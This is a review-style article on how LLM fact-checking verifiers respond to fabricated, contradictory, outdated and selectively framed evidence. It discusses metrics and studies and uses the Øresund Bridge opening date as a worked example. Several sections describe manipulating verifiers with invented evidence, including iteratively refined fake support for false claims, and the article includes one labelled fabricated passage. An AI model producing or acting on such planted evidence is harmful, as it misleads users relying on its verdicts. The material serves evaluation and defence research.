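# How language models that check facts respond to contradictory and fabricated evidence, and whether constructed tests predict behaviour on the open web

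## How a language model checks a claim against evidence

Automated fact verification means using software to judge whether a statement is true. Human fact-checkers at newspapers and specialist organisations pick a statement, look for documents that bear on it, and publish a judgement with their reasons. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work. A language model in this role is a *verifier*. The statement it checks is the *claim*, the passages it receives with the claim are the *evidence*, and its judgement is the *verdict*. The verdict can be true, false or not enough evidence, and sometimes comes with a probability.

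Verifiers are needed partly because language models write fluent text that is often wrong. Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, had human annotators check paragraphs that four models had written on Wikipedia topics. Even GPT-3.5, the best of the four, produced a wholly factual paragraph less than a quarter of the time. Yet models of the same kind were decent checkers, and when given passages from Wikipedia they judged the simpler claims correctly more than nine times in ten. That figure is for honest passages, but a search can also return a hoax, an old forecast or two pages that disagree, and it is much less clear how a verifier will respond to those.

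### From claim to verdict

*SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, lists the stages that earlier surveys agree on: finding claims worth checking, matching them against previously checked claims, retrieving evidence, predicting whether the claim is true, and writing a justification. Bad evidence enters at the retrieval stage and can make the prediction wrong.

A model can search for the claim "The Øresund Bridge opened in 1999", about the road and rail bridge between Denmark and Sweden, as written because it is short and complete. "It opened in 1999" would first need the bridge's name, and Guan and colleagues found that verdicts on such sentences improved when ChatGPT first replaced the pronouns with names. Longer claims may need splitting. In the procedure of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model breaks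 a complex claim into sub-claims, collects results from Google Search, and then produces a justification and a verdict on the original claim.

The next step is to produce a search query. Guan and colleagues used the claim and any text that preceded it. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a system in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, writes the queries. The wording can affect which pages the search returns. A search for "Øresund Bridge opened 1999" tends to favour pages where that year appears near the bridge's name, while "Øresund Bridge opening date" doesn't specify a year.

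The search returns a ranked list of passages, and software pastes the top few into the prompt, the text the model receives as input. The prompt also contains the claim and a request to judge whether it is factually correct, in the simplest case by answering "A" for yes or "B" for no. The model's reply is the verdict. If the designer leaves the publisher's name and the date out of the prompt, the model can use only the wording of the passages and what it learned in training.

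This process is a single pass, with one search, one prompt and one answer. Guan and colleagues listed that as a limitation of their set-up, and newer systems add more steps. The system in *ClaimCheck* summarises each article before judging the claim and can run more searches if the first ones leave a gap. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) presents an agent, a model that chooses its own next step, with four tools: a web search, two searches of scholarly papers and a way to run code. The agent gives a confidence and a source level with its verdict. *OpenFC* (2026) trains one compact model to reformulate queries, inspect sources and decide when to stop. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) instead gives an agent written rules modelled on the skills of human experts, including a four-tier ranking of source reliability, guidance on conflicting evidence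 and a compulsory search for counter-evidence.

Unlike the single-pass verifier, an agent of this sort can search for a second page about the bridge. But the model still bases its verdict on a set of passages, and those passages can be wrong.

### The factuality score

A bare yes or no hides how close the decision was. Guan and colleagues therefore turned the model's answer into a number between 0 and 1. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Guan's group fixed two lists of answer words. The list $L_A$ holds the words that mean "factual": "A", "a", "Yes", "yes" and "YES". The list $L_B$ holds "B", "b", "No", "no" and "NO". The factuality score is

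$$p = \frac{\sum_{w \in L_A} P(w)}{\sum_{w \in L_A \cup L_B} P(w)}$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the word $w$ at the first point in its output where an answer word appears. In words: the probability of the "true" answers, divided by the probability of all valid answers.

Suppose a verifier receives the bridge claim with some honest passages, and at that point the model gives "A" a probability of 0.12, "Yes" 0.03, "B" 0.54 and "No" 0.06. The remaining 0.25 goes to words on neither list. Then

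$$p = \frac{0.12 + 0.03}{0.12 + 0.03 + 0.54 + 0.06} = \frac{0.15}{0.75} = 0.20$$

A score below 0.5 counts as "false", which is right. Now swap the honest passages for one that puts the opening in 1999, and let the "true" words rise to 0.60 in total while the "false" words fall to 0.15. The score becomes 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, and the verdict is wrong. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

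The score is set to 0.5 if the model's reply contains no valid answer word, so 0.5 can mean either an even split or a failed reply. There is also no separate value for "not enough evidence". ChatGPT's probabilities were unavailable, so Guan's group recorded 1 for "A" and 0 for "B". If a false passage made ChatGPT much more likely to choose the wrong answer but did not change its reply, the score would stay the same.

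### Where the passages come from

Researchers usually take their evidence from one of two places. The first is a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Guan and colleagues split a copy into 100-word passages and retrieved ten for each claim with Contriever, a program that matches texts by learned representations of their meaning. They had compared Contriever with BM25, an older method that matches words. On FEVER, a set of claims that crowd workers wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences, the ten Contriever passages contained about 95% of the words of the *gold evidence*, the passages that human annotators had marked as settling the claim. The BM25 passages contained 88%. The gap was wider on claims derived from real search-engine queries, at 89% for Contriever and 64% for BM25.

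A fixed copy of Wikipedia lets all researchers test on the same text, which does not change between experiments. Guan's group also valued Wikipedia's relative reliability, and told their human annotators to use nothing else because so much on the internet is noisy, biased or unvalidated. Cutting the text every 100 words can easily separate related sentences, such as one about a bridge's completion and another about its opening.

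The other source is a live search engine. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) used two to build the DRUID dataset, described in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged and collected the top 20 results for each from Google and from Bing. They then cut the pages into paragraphs and used a second program, a re-ranker, to put the paragraphs most relevant to the claim first. Each claim ended up with at most five pieces of evidence, one of them the summary from the fact-checkers' own article. Because a re-ranker scores relevance rather than truth, it can rank a fluent hoax about the bridge's opening day highly for a claim about that day.

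The choice between the two sources also determines which problems a researcher sees. Hagström and colleagues remark that researchers who study retrieval in general tend to overlook misinformation, possibly because their collections usually consist of Wikipedia or other curated text.

### 1999 or 2000?

The Øresund Bridge opened on 1 July 2000. Øresundsbron, the company that operates the bridge, records in the timeline on its *Press Contact* page that King Carl Gustaf of Sweden and Queen Margrethe of Denmark opened it that day. The milestones on the Institution of Civil Engineers' *oresund bridge* page give the same date. The operator also lists an event on 14 August 1999, when the last span went into place and 8,000 bridge builders gathered with Crown Princess Victoria of Sweden and Crown Prince Frederik of Denmark. That event could be mistaken for the opening, but the bridge was not yet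 carrying traffic.

Honest writers have failed to distinguish clearly between the two occasions. Kongehuset's *Indvielser af broer og andre anlægsprojekter gennem tiden* (2024), a photo gallery from the Danish royal household, correctly dates the two heirs' meeting to 14 August 1999, but the caption places it "i forbindelse med broens indvielse" (in connection with the bridge's inauguration). Anyone who takes "inauguration" to mean "opening" will count that caption as support for the false claim.

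The word "completed" causes a similar problem. The operator says construction ended in 1999, whereas nordics.info's *A short history of the Oresund Bridge* gives 2000 as the year of completion. Sources can also differ by a day on the opening. The Irish Times' *Sweden, Denmark linked 7,000 years on*, published on the day of the ceremony, mentions a 6.09 a.m. train from Malmö to Copenhagen the next morning, so a writer who counts from the start of regular trains might well give 2 July. The one-day difference doesn't matter here, because either date refutes 1999. A verifier has to work out which disagreements affect the claim.

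### What can be wrong with the evidence

*Fabricated evidence* is evidence whose decisive content is false and was invented by a person or program. A fabricated passage about the bridge might read, "Queen Margrethe and King Carl Gustaf opened the Øresund Bridge to traffic on 14 August 1999, and thousands of motorists crossed before midnight." The passage uses real people and a real date to describe an event that never happened. The royal household's caption is not fabricated, even if it is misleading, because the meeting it describes did take place.

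*Contradictory evidence* is a set of passages of which some support the claim and others refute it, so no single passage can show it. The invented report above contradicts the operator's timeline because the report is fabricated. The royal caption clashes with the same timeline in much the same way, although neither is fabricated. In *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey of conflicting information in language data, Liu and Roth (2025) separate clashes like the second, which come from ambiguity, from cases where sources give conflicting evidence on a clear factual question. In the bridge example, the ambiguous word is "inauguration", and a good verifier would resolve the clash by noticing that the two passages describe different events.

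*Selectively framed evidence* consists of true statements chosen or arranged to suggest something false. Every fact in this example comes from the bridge operator's timeline: "1999 was the year of the Øresund link. In March the first car drove through its tunnel, in August the heirs to both thrones met on the bridge, and in December workers laid the last of the railway." The passage never says that the bridge opened in 1999, but it suggests this by leaving out the actual opening in July 2000. Liu and Roth discuss framing in matters of opinion, where news media stress some aspects of a story over others to advance a political view, but the same technique can mislead readers about a date.

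*Outdated evidence* was accurate, or at least reasonable, when it was written, but circumstances have since changed. On 28 October 1999 the EU newspaper European Voice (1999) reported that the managers wanted the link open to the public "next summer", with a bonus for the contractors if it opened on 1 July but none for 2 or 3 July. With its date attached, the article is decent evidence against the claim. If the software splits the page into paragraphs and separates this one from the date, nobody can tell which summer the writer meant. Forecasts raise a related problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ancient Nordic Rivals Link Up in Bridge Project*, from 1997, says the link is "expected to open in 2000". The forecast came true, but a verifier with only that passage would have to assume the plan was carried out on time, and many large building projects miss their dates.

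*Insufficient evidence* is on the topic but does not settle the claim. The opening lines of Bridge Design & Engineering's *Danish-Swedish gap bridged* (1999) accurately report that the final section went into position in August and that the crown prince and crown princess met there, but they give no opening date. The right response to those lines alone is "not enough evidence", although the mention of a ceremony and a physical link leans towards the false claim. When Hagström and colleagues had crowd workers label the evidence in DRUID, they allowed for such leanings by including four kinds of insufficient evidence between "supports" and "refutes": leaning towards support, neutral, internally contradictory, and leaning towards refutation.

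The categories overlap. The framed passage about 1999 is, strictly speaking, also insufficient, because it never mentions an opening. It differs from other insufficient passages because a hasty reader will draw a false conclusion from it. An old article can be both outdated and insufficient.

### Conflict with memory and conflict between passages

A verifier's *parametric knowledge* is what it learned in training and can state without evidence, which may well include the date of a famous bridge. A *memory conflict* occurs when the evidence disagrees with that knowledge. Hagström and colleagues detect it by asking the model for a verdict without evidence and checking whether that verdict is "true" when the passage's stance is "false", or the reverse. They also cite two terms from earlier work, "context-memory conflict" for this case and "inter-context conflict" for passages that contradict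 each other.

Memory conflict and conflict between passages can occur separately. If a verifier receives only the invented report of a 1999 opening, the evidence is consistent, but a model that learned the year 2000 in training has a memory conflict. A model that never learned the date has no conflict, even though the passage is false. Conflict between passages depends only on the evidence, so it is present whichever model receives it.

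The model's memory is not always more reliable than the evidence. Liu and Roth give the example of a question about who runs Amazon Web Services, where the supplied text names Matt Garman, chief executive from June 2024, and the model's memory supplies Andy Jassy. The verifier should follow the evidence in this case, but not in the bridge example, where the report is fabricated. It cannot distinguish the two cases from the memory conflict alone.

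This makes any test harder to interpret. A verifier that rejects the fabricated report may have found something suspicious in it, or may just have learned the right date in training. In the second case, its success would be little evidence that it could spot a fabricated report about last week's news.

### A test made of invented sentences

Guan and colleagues tested the effect of false evidence by having ChatGPT write it. ChatGPT stated the opposite of each true claim and paraphrased each false one. For the bridge claim, it might write "The Øresund Bridge was inaugurated in 1999". The verifier then received the generated sentence as evidence, either alone or with the gold evidence, and its accuracy fell steeply in both cases.

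This is *constructed evidence*, made for a test. *Natural evidence* is material that people or organisations, such as the royal gallery or the trade magazine, published for their own reasons and that a search found. The invented sentence has no author, date or surrounding story, and it repeats the claim almost word for word. Few real pages about the bridge, even misleading ones, look like that.

The researchers acknowledged this problem, writing in their limitations that the automatically made evidence "does not occur naturally and may exhibit many artifacts". An *artefact* here is a trace of how the test material was made that changes the model's behaviour and is absent from the material the test represents. A near-copy of the claim could be one. A verifier might change its verdict because the wording matches so closely, but keep its verdict when given a longer false article, or the reverse.

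Their second doubt was about where the evidence came from. They expected fake or contradictory passages to be very rare in searches of Wikipedia and much more common in searches of the internet. Liu and Roth cite a later count that found conflicting evidence for a quarter of the unambiguous factual questions put to Google. If the expectation is right, the ordinary Wikipedia tests, on which verifiers do so well, seldom contain the cases that verifiers would handle worst. The one test that did contain those cases used sentences that nobody would have published, so it doesn't show whether a verifier that accepts an invented sentence about a bridge would also accept a false page that someone had a reason to put online.

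## What counts as a robust verdict, and how it is measured

Whether a verdict counts as a failure depends on the standard it has to meet, and published tests use different standards, often without naming them. For example, a verifier that reads the invented report of a 1999 royal opening of the Øresund Bridge and answers "true" is wrong about the bridge's history, but it has done what many prompts ask, which is to judge the claim by the passages supplied.

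### Three standards

Under the *evidence standard*, a verdict is right if it follows from the passages in the prompt. The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a framework for writing out a language model's knowledge as an encyclopedia, applies this standard strictly. The verifier may answer "supported" only if the evidence states or directly implies the claim, and "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. Otherwise, it must answer "insufficient". Without that rule, a careless judge treats claims missing from the evidence as refuted and counts too many as false.

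Under the *truth standard*, a verdict is right if it matches the world. Researchers have no direct access to the right answers, so they judge claims by what sources they trust support as of a particular date. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains fixed in advance, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They also attached a reference time to the labels, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change.

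Under the *conflict standard*, a verifier whose passages disagree has to report the disagreement. Many answer formats don't allow this. Hagström and colleagues let their models choose between "True", "False" and "None", and expected "None" for every kind of insufficient evidence. "None" is therefore the correct answer both for a passage that contradicts itself and for one that doesn't address the claim.

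The claim is again "The Øresund Bridge opened in 1999". The fabricated passage, in which the two monarchs open the bridge to traffic on 14 August 1999, shows how far the standards differ.

| Evidence in the prompt | Evidence standard | Truth standard | Conflict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fabricated passage alone | True | False | No conflict to report |
| The fabricated passage and the operator's timeline | No clear answer | False | The sources disagree |

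When a model is given only the fabricated passage, no reply passes both standards. The reply "true" passes only the evidence standard, and "false" passes only the truth standard.

A verdict that follows the evidence is easy to audit, because readers can check the reasoning against the passages, and it doesn't depend on what a model learned years ago. But this standard lets whoever controls the evidence control the verdict. The truth standard is presumably what most users want, but a verifier can't always meet it. If it has only one false passage about an unfamiliar event, it may have no way to know that the passage is false. Reporting the conflict is honest when the sources are about equally good, but when they aren't, it lets a hoaxer make a settled date look "disputed" with a single page.

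### Accuracy against a baseline

The simplest measure is accuracy under the truth standard, reported separately for each kind of evidence. Guan and colleagues also ran their verifiers with no evidence, as a baseline. On the FEVER claims, ChatGPT was right 82.0% of the time without evidence, 94.4% with the gold evidence, and 24.0% with a single generated sentence that contradicted the truth. Because ChatGPT judged most of these claims correctly without evidence, the 24.0% cannot be explained by a lack of knowledge.

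A baseline of initial accuracy can also distinguish two models that look alike after seeing false evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) took claims from fact-checking datasets and had GPT-4o rewrite the gold evidence to make it false. They then measured how many of each model's initially correct verdicts survived. For both DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-32B, the surviving verdicts covered about 45% of all claims. But Qwen3-32B had initially been correct on 88% of claims and DeepSeek-v3 on 64%, so Qwen3-32B lost 43 percentage points and DeepSeek-v3 only 19.

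Accuracy can fall below the baseline even when the evidence contains nothing false. When Guan's group gave ChatGPT ten random Wikipedia passages, its accuracy on FEVER dropped to 61.5%, although none of the passages was meant to deceive. The prompt allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. A model that answers "no" because the passages don't support the claim is judging by the evidence standard, but under the truth standard that answer is wrong whenever the claim is true.

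Sun and colleagues go a step further and sort the claims by the model's verdict before it receives any evidence. They ask for that verdict several times. If the answers all agree, they class the model as confident about the claim, and otherwise as uncertain. The *correction rate* (CR) is the share of initially wrong verdicts that become right with genuine evidence. The *persistence rate* (PR) is the share of initially right verdicts that stay right with false evidence. The two combine into a margin:

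$$\text{Margin} = \text{CR} - (1 - \text{PR}) = \text{CR} + \text{PR} - 1$$

The term 1 − PR is the rate at which false evidence misleads the model, so the margin compares how often the model is corrected with how often it is misled. The margin is 0 both for a verifier that never changes its verdict (PR = 1, CR = 0) and for one that follows every passage (PR = 0, CR = 1). It is positive only if the verifier responds more to genuine evidence than to false evidence.

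Of the seven models, DeepSeek-v3 scored highest (+0.235) and Llama3-8B lowest (−0.661). These scores seem to be on a wider scale than the formula suggests. DeepSeek-v3's published rates give a margin of about 0.12 where the model was confident and about 0.11 where it was uncertain, and +0.235 is the sum of the two. Its actual margin is therefore closer to 12 percentage points than 23. CR and PR are also measured on different claims, CR on those the model got wrong and PR on those it got right. If the claims it got wrong are harder, the margin will understate how well the model uses good evidence.

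### Belief on a scale of 1 to 5

Accuracy changes only when a verdict flips. To measure smaller shifts, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, asked models to rate their belief in a claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). They had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on news articles, produce evidence for them and revise that evidence over several rounds. The baseline was the score for the claim without evidence. Their main result is that belief in the false claims rose by 93.0% on average.

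Percentage change is a poor measure of whether a verdict has changed, because it doesn't show whether the average score crossed the midpoint of 3, which separates disbelief from belief. On the most obviously false claims, GPT-5's average score rose about 100% after one round of revision, from 1.19 to 2.39, but it was still on the side of disbelief. On claims of medium difficulty, Qwen2.5-72B's average rose only 46%, from 2.41 to 3.53, which was enough to move it from disbelief to belief.

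The percentage increase depends on the scale's starting number, 1, which is arbitrary. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, GPT-5's scores would have been 0.19 and 1.39, a rise of more than 600%. The change in points is the same under either numbering. It was 1.20 for GPT-5 and 1.12 for Qwen2.5-72B, so the two shifts were nearly equal.

Individual claims can also score above 3 when the average is below it. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.39, with a standard deviation of 1.23. Scores between 1 and 3 couldn't vary that much around that average, so some claims must have scored 4 or 5. The share of claims above the midpoint would therefore be more useful than the average or its percentage change.

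The wording of the question creates a further difficulty. Wan and colleagues ask whether the model believes the claim "based on the provided evidence", which is close to the evidence standard, but they then count belief in a false claim as a failure, which is the truth standard. The baseline prompt has the same wording, with a blank where the evidence would be. A low score there might reflect the lack of evidence rather than knowledge that the claim is false. In that case, part of the rise when evidence is added would be a reasonable response to having some.

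### Measures of context use

*Context use* is how far a verdict moves in the direction the evidence points. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of techniques for making models use evidence better, measures it with a binary score. If the passage is relevant, the model gets 1 for giving the answer the passage favours. If the passage is irrelevant, the model gets 1 for keeping the answer it gave without evidence. Any other answer gets 0.

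This reverses the truth standard whenever the evidence is false. A verifier that answers "true" to the fabricated bridge passage scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for binary context use. ChatGPT's 24.0% accuracy with contradicting sentences would likewise become a context use of about 76% if every reply were a plain yes or no. Anyone comparing two papers has to check whether a higher score means more correct answers or more agreement with the evidence.

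The binary score also can't distinguish a verdict that the evidence changed from one that already agreed with it. If a model would have answered "false" anyway, and the passage refutes the claim, the model scores 1 even if the passage made no difference. *Accumulated context usage* (ACU), an earlier measure that Hagström and colleagues introduced with the DRUID dataset, avoids this problem by using changes in probability.

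Let $P(t \mid C)$ be the probability of the answer $t$ when the model has only the claim $C$, and $P(t \mid C, E)$ its probability when the model also has the evidence $E$. The answer can be True, None or False. The rescaled change for each answer is

$$\Delta P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid C, E) - P(t \mid C)}{1 - P(t \mid C)} & \text{if } P(t \mid C, E) \ge P(t \mid C) \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(t \mid C, E) - P(t \mid C)}{P(t \mid C)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

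The first line divides a rise by the largest rise that was possible, and the second divides a fall by the largest possible fall. A probability that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 has covered half the available distance, so it counts as +0.5. The score then averages the three changes:

$$\text{ACU} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{t} D(t)\, \Delta P(t)$$

Here $D(t)$ is +1 if the evidence should make the answer more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. Refuting evidence, for example, should make False more likely and True and None less likely. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the model moved away from the evidence.

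Suppose a verifier leans towards the false claim that the bridge opened in 1999, and then receives the operator's timeline, which refutes it. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Answer | Without evidence | With evidence | Rescaled change | Desired direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 / 0.7 = −0.571 | −1 | +0.571 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| False | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 / 0.8 = +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

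The contributions add up to 1.071, and dividing by three gives an ACU of about 0.36. The verdict has changed from "true" to "false", but the score is well below 1 because the model still gives True a probability of 0.3 and hasn't lowered the probability of None.

The rescaling can exaggerate very small changes in probability. If the probability of None had fallen from 0.001 to 0.0001, the rescaled change would be −0.9, which alone would add 0.3 to the ACU. That is nearly as much as the whole swing in the example, although no user would notice the change.

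The ACU formula does not take into account whether the claim or the evidence is true. If the claim had been true and the refuting passage forged, the same probabilities would still give 0.36. Hagström and colleagues built the measure to compare how models use constructed and retrieved passages, and it does not need to account for truth for that purpose. But a high ACU is a good result only if the model was right to follow the evidence.

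### What the verifier already knows

The model's parametric knowledge confounds all these measures, because the model may reach a correct verdict without using the passages, as with the date of the bridge.

A verifier can judge many claims correctly using only what it learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compares methods on nine datasets, using a score for which 100 is perfect. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 with no evidence, while a retrieval method using the much smaller model Phi-4-mini averaged 76.5. GPT-4.1's scores varied widely between datasets, however. It scored 99.5 on a set of rule-generated claims about cities and 62.8 on a multilingual set. A test of fabricated evidence that used the city claims would therefore measure how GPT-4.1 responds when it already knows nearly all the answers.

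Most of these studies ask the model for a verdict without evidence, which shows what it learned in training. This can't establish whether the model still relies on its training when it is given evidence, so researchers have to change the evidence and check whether the verdict changes.

### Taking the evidence away

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness by deleting the evidence a verifier cites. The verifier receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds. The full evidence settles every claim, so a verifier that holds to the evidence standard should switch to "not enough evidence" as soon as the support is gone.

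If $a_0$ is the accuracy with all the evidence and $a_r$ the accuracy after $r$ rounds of deletion, counted against the original labels, the three measures are

$$\text{IS} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0} \qquad \text{ER} = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0} \qquad \text{IO} = 1 - \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}$$

Immediate sensitivity (IS) is the share of accuracy lost after the first deletion, and end-state retention (ER) is the share lost by the end. The name "end-state retention" is confusing, because a high ER means that the verifier retained little accuracy. The ideal offset (IO) takes in all four rounds. A high value on any of the three measures means that the verdicts depended on the evidence. The results on FEVER, in per cent, were as follows.

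| Verifier | Accuracy with all evidence | IS | ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after standard fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 11.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after REAL | 95.66 | 99.06 | 99.99 |

When the sentences it had cited were removed, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the original verdict on about 47% of the claims, down from 83%, which means it kept 56% of its accuracy. Sometimes it cited an irrelevant sentence instead. The models switched between "supported" and "refuted" in under 3% of cases at worst, so the falls in accuracy reflect a shift to "not enough evidence" rather than random guessing.

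Deng and colleagues' table does not fully support their conclusion that off-the-shelf verifiers rely more on their parametric knowledge than on the evidence. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite lost three-quarters of its accuracy at the first deletion and almost all of it by the fourth. A verifier may also reasonably keep its verdict after one deletion because the remaining sentences may still support it. If somebody deletes the operator's timeline but leaves the engineers' page with the same opening date, "false" is still the right verdict on the 1999 claim. Llama-3.1-8B cited only 69% of the gold sentences at the start, so plenty of good evidence could have remained after the first deletion. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations.

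The final round is a better test of whether a model relies on memory, because repeated deletions remove redundant evidence but not what the model has memorised. In that round, Llama-3.1-8B still had 32% of its original accuracy and GPT-4o-mini had 22%. For these two models, at least, a fair share of the verdicts probably did not depend on the passages.

For support, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B's internal state just before it answered with its state when it had only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. On three of the four datasets, the state drifted towards this memory-only state as evidence was removed. Some drift is expected, since a prompt with less evidence is more like a prompt with none. But a retrained version of the model drifted less on the same test, so the shrinking prompt can't fully explain the drift.

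### REAL

The retrained version is the outcome of a method that Deng and colleagues call REAL, for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model claims with their evidence and rewards the right label. The model never meets a case where the evidence is missing, so nothing discourages it from answering out of memory. REAL presents every claim twice. In one version the evidence is complete, and the model has to produce the correct label $l^*$ and cite the gold sentences $E^*$. In the other version the gold sentences are gone, and the model has to answer "not enough evidence" and cite nothing. The quantity that training minimises is

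$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) \; - \; \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S_{\text{abl}})$$

where $c$ is the claim, $S$ the full list of sentences, $S_{\text{abl}}$ the list without the gold sentences, and NEI the label for "not enough evidence". Annotators often mark one sufficient sentence and skip the others, and a leftover sentence would make the second half of the lesson wrong. The researchers therefore had three language models search for further supporting sentences, and added those that most of the three had picked.

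An ordinary accuracy test on FEVER barely distinguishes standard fine-tuning from REAL, since the resulting models scored within about half a point of each other. After the first deletion, however, the model trained with standard fine-tuning kept 89% of its accuracy, while the one trained with REAL kept less than 1%.

Although REAL was trained only on FEVER, its dependence on evidence carried over to scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, where IS stayed above 92. Accuracy didn't always carry over as well. On the climate claims in Climate-FEVER, REAL reached 74.86% and standard fine-tuning 84.45%. The evidence in that set consists of isolated sentences from several sources, which may have led REAL to abstain more often. Deng's group had left out all claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence", so every abstention on the full evidence counted as a mistake. The gap of about ten points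 may therefore come from training the model to the evidence standard but scoring it by the truth standard.

REAL is also not a defence against fabrication, and is not presented as one. It removed evidence but never falsified it. A model that has learned to depend on whatever is in the prompt may well be easier to fool with an invented report of a royal opening than one that sticks to the year 2000 from memory.

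### The verifier that ignores everything

Stubbornness has its own problems, which a thought experiment brings out. Imagine a verifier that throws away all evidence and answers from memory. It knows a stock of old facts perfectly, and it guesses about anything more recent. Compare it with a credulous verifier that follows every passage, and with a discerning one that usually tells good passages from bad. Their accuracy might look like this (in per cent, with invented figures for the discerning verifier):

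| Verifier | Old facts, fabricated evidence | Old facts, genuine evidence | News, fabricated evidence | News, genuine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all evidence | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Follows all evidence | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Discerning | 90 | 100 | 70 | 90 |

A verifier that ignores all evidence scores 100 in the first column, so a test using only old facts and fabricated evidence would rate it perfectly robust. It is useless as a fact-checker, because it can't learn what happened last week from any page it reads. Adding genuine evidence for the same old facts doesn't reveal the problem, since it scores 100 there too. The weakness shows up only in the last column, where the evidence is genuine and the verifier doesn't already know the answer.

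A test of robustness therefore needs genuine evidence as a control, for claims that the model gets wrong or can't answer from memory. Sun and colleagues' correction rate meets this requirement for older claims. They also collected 3,995 claims about events after the models' training, but tested them only with genuine evidence, reasoning that a model has no correct prior verdict to defend. This leaves out fabricated news, which is arguably the most important case on the open web. All 3,995 claims were also true, so a verifier that answered "true" whenever it received a passage would have scored perfectly.

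Wan and colleagues' main experiment has the opposite gap, because it includes false claims with fabricated support but no true claims with genuine support. In their proposed defence, a second model warns the verifier about the intent behind the evidence. The warnings lowered belief in the false claims, but without true claims as a control, it is unclear whether they would have lowered belief in those just as much.

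For news, the control also limits what a verifier can be expected to do. If it receives a single passage with no publisher, date or second source, and the fabricated passages read exactly like the genuine ones, it will accept false passages at the same rate as true ones, whatever rule it follows. It can tell them apart only if something else in the prompt distinguishes them.

Genuine and fabricated evidence in a test should differ in a way that also distinguishes them on real pages. Guan and colleagues included genuine evidence, but ChatGPT's invented sentences differed from it in length and style as well as in truth, which might account for part of the gap between 94.4% and 24.0%.

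## What verifiers do with fabricated evidence

The 2023 experiment by Guan and colleagues is still a good place to start, although its models are out of date, because it tested two very different verifiers on the same false sentences. One was ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The other was FLAN-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) that its developers had tuned to follow instructions on more than 1,800 tasks.

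### A false sentence against the model's memory

ChatGPT wrote the false sentences by reversing true claims and paraphrasing false ones. The claims came from FEVER and FM2, a harder set that players of an online game wrote to fool one another. A verifier guessing at random would get about half the claims right. The two models' accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Evidence | FLAN-T5, FEVER | ChatGPT, FEVER | FLAN-T5, FM2 | ChatGPT, FM2 |
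|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 82.0 | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| Gold evidence | 93.3 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| Ten random passages | 64.8 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| False sentence alone | 9.4 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 28.2 |
| False sentence and gold evidence | 48.1 | 58.9 | 29.9 | 43.7 |

The false sentence lowered both models' accuracy to far below chance, so it pushed them towards the wrong verdict rather than just confusing them. Adding the gold evidence to the prompt recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and on FM2 both models were still wrong more often than right.

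Guan and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT relied less on the evidence than FLAN-T5 did, and more on its own knowledge. ChatGPT did have more knowledge to draw on, since it beat FLAN-T5 by over seven points on both sets when neither model had any evidence.

Other figures in the table fit this explanation badly. ChatGPT knew the FEVER claims much better than the FM2 claims, yet it resisted the false sentence slightly better on FM2. Poor writing in the false sentences can't explain this, because the same sentences misled FLAN-T5 on almost 97% of the FM2 claims. A model that strongly trusts its own knowledge should also be able to ignore ten random, irrelevant passages, but ChatGPT lost 20.5 points on FEVER when given them, while FLAN-T5 lost only 9.6.

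A competing explanation is that the models were following instructions. A verifier that applies the evidence standard has to answer "no" when its only passage contradicts the claim, so it would score close to zero on this test even if it applied the standard perfectly. FLAN-T5's 3.4% on FM2 is close to that score. FLAN-T5 had also been trained on this task, because its training data included SciFact, a set of scientific claims with gold evidence. ChatGPT may have applied the same standard less consistently.

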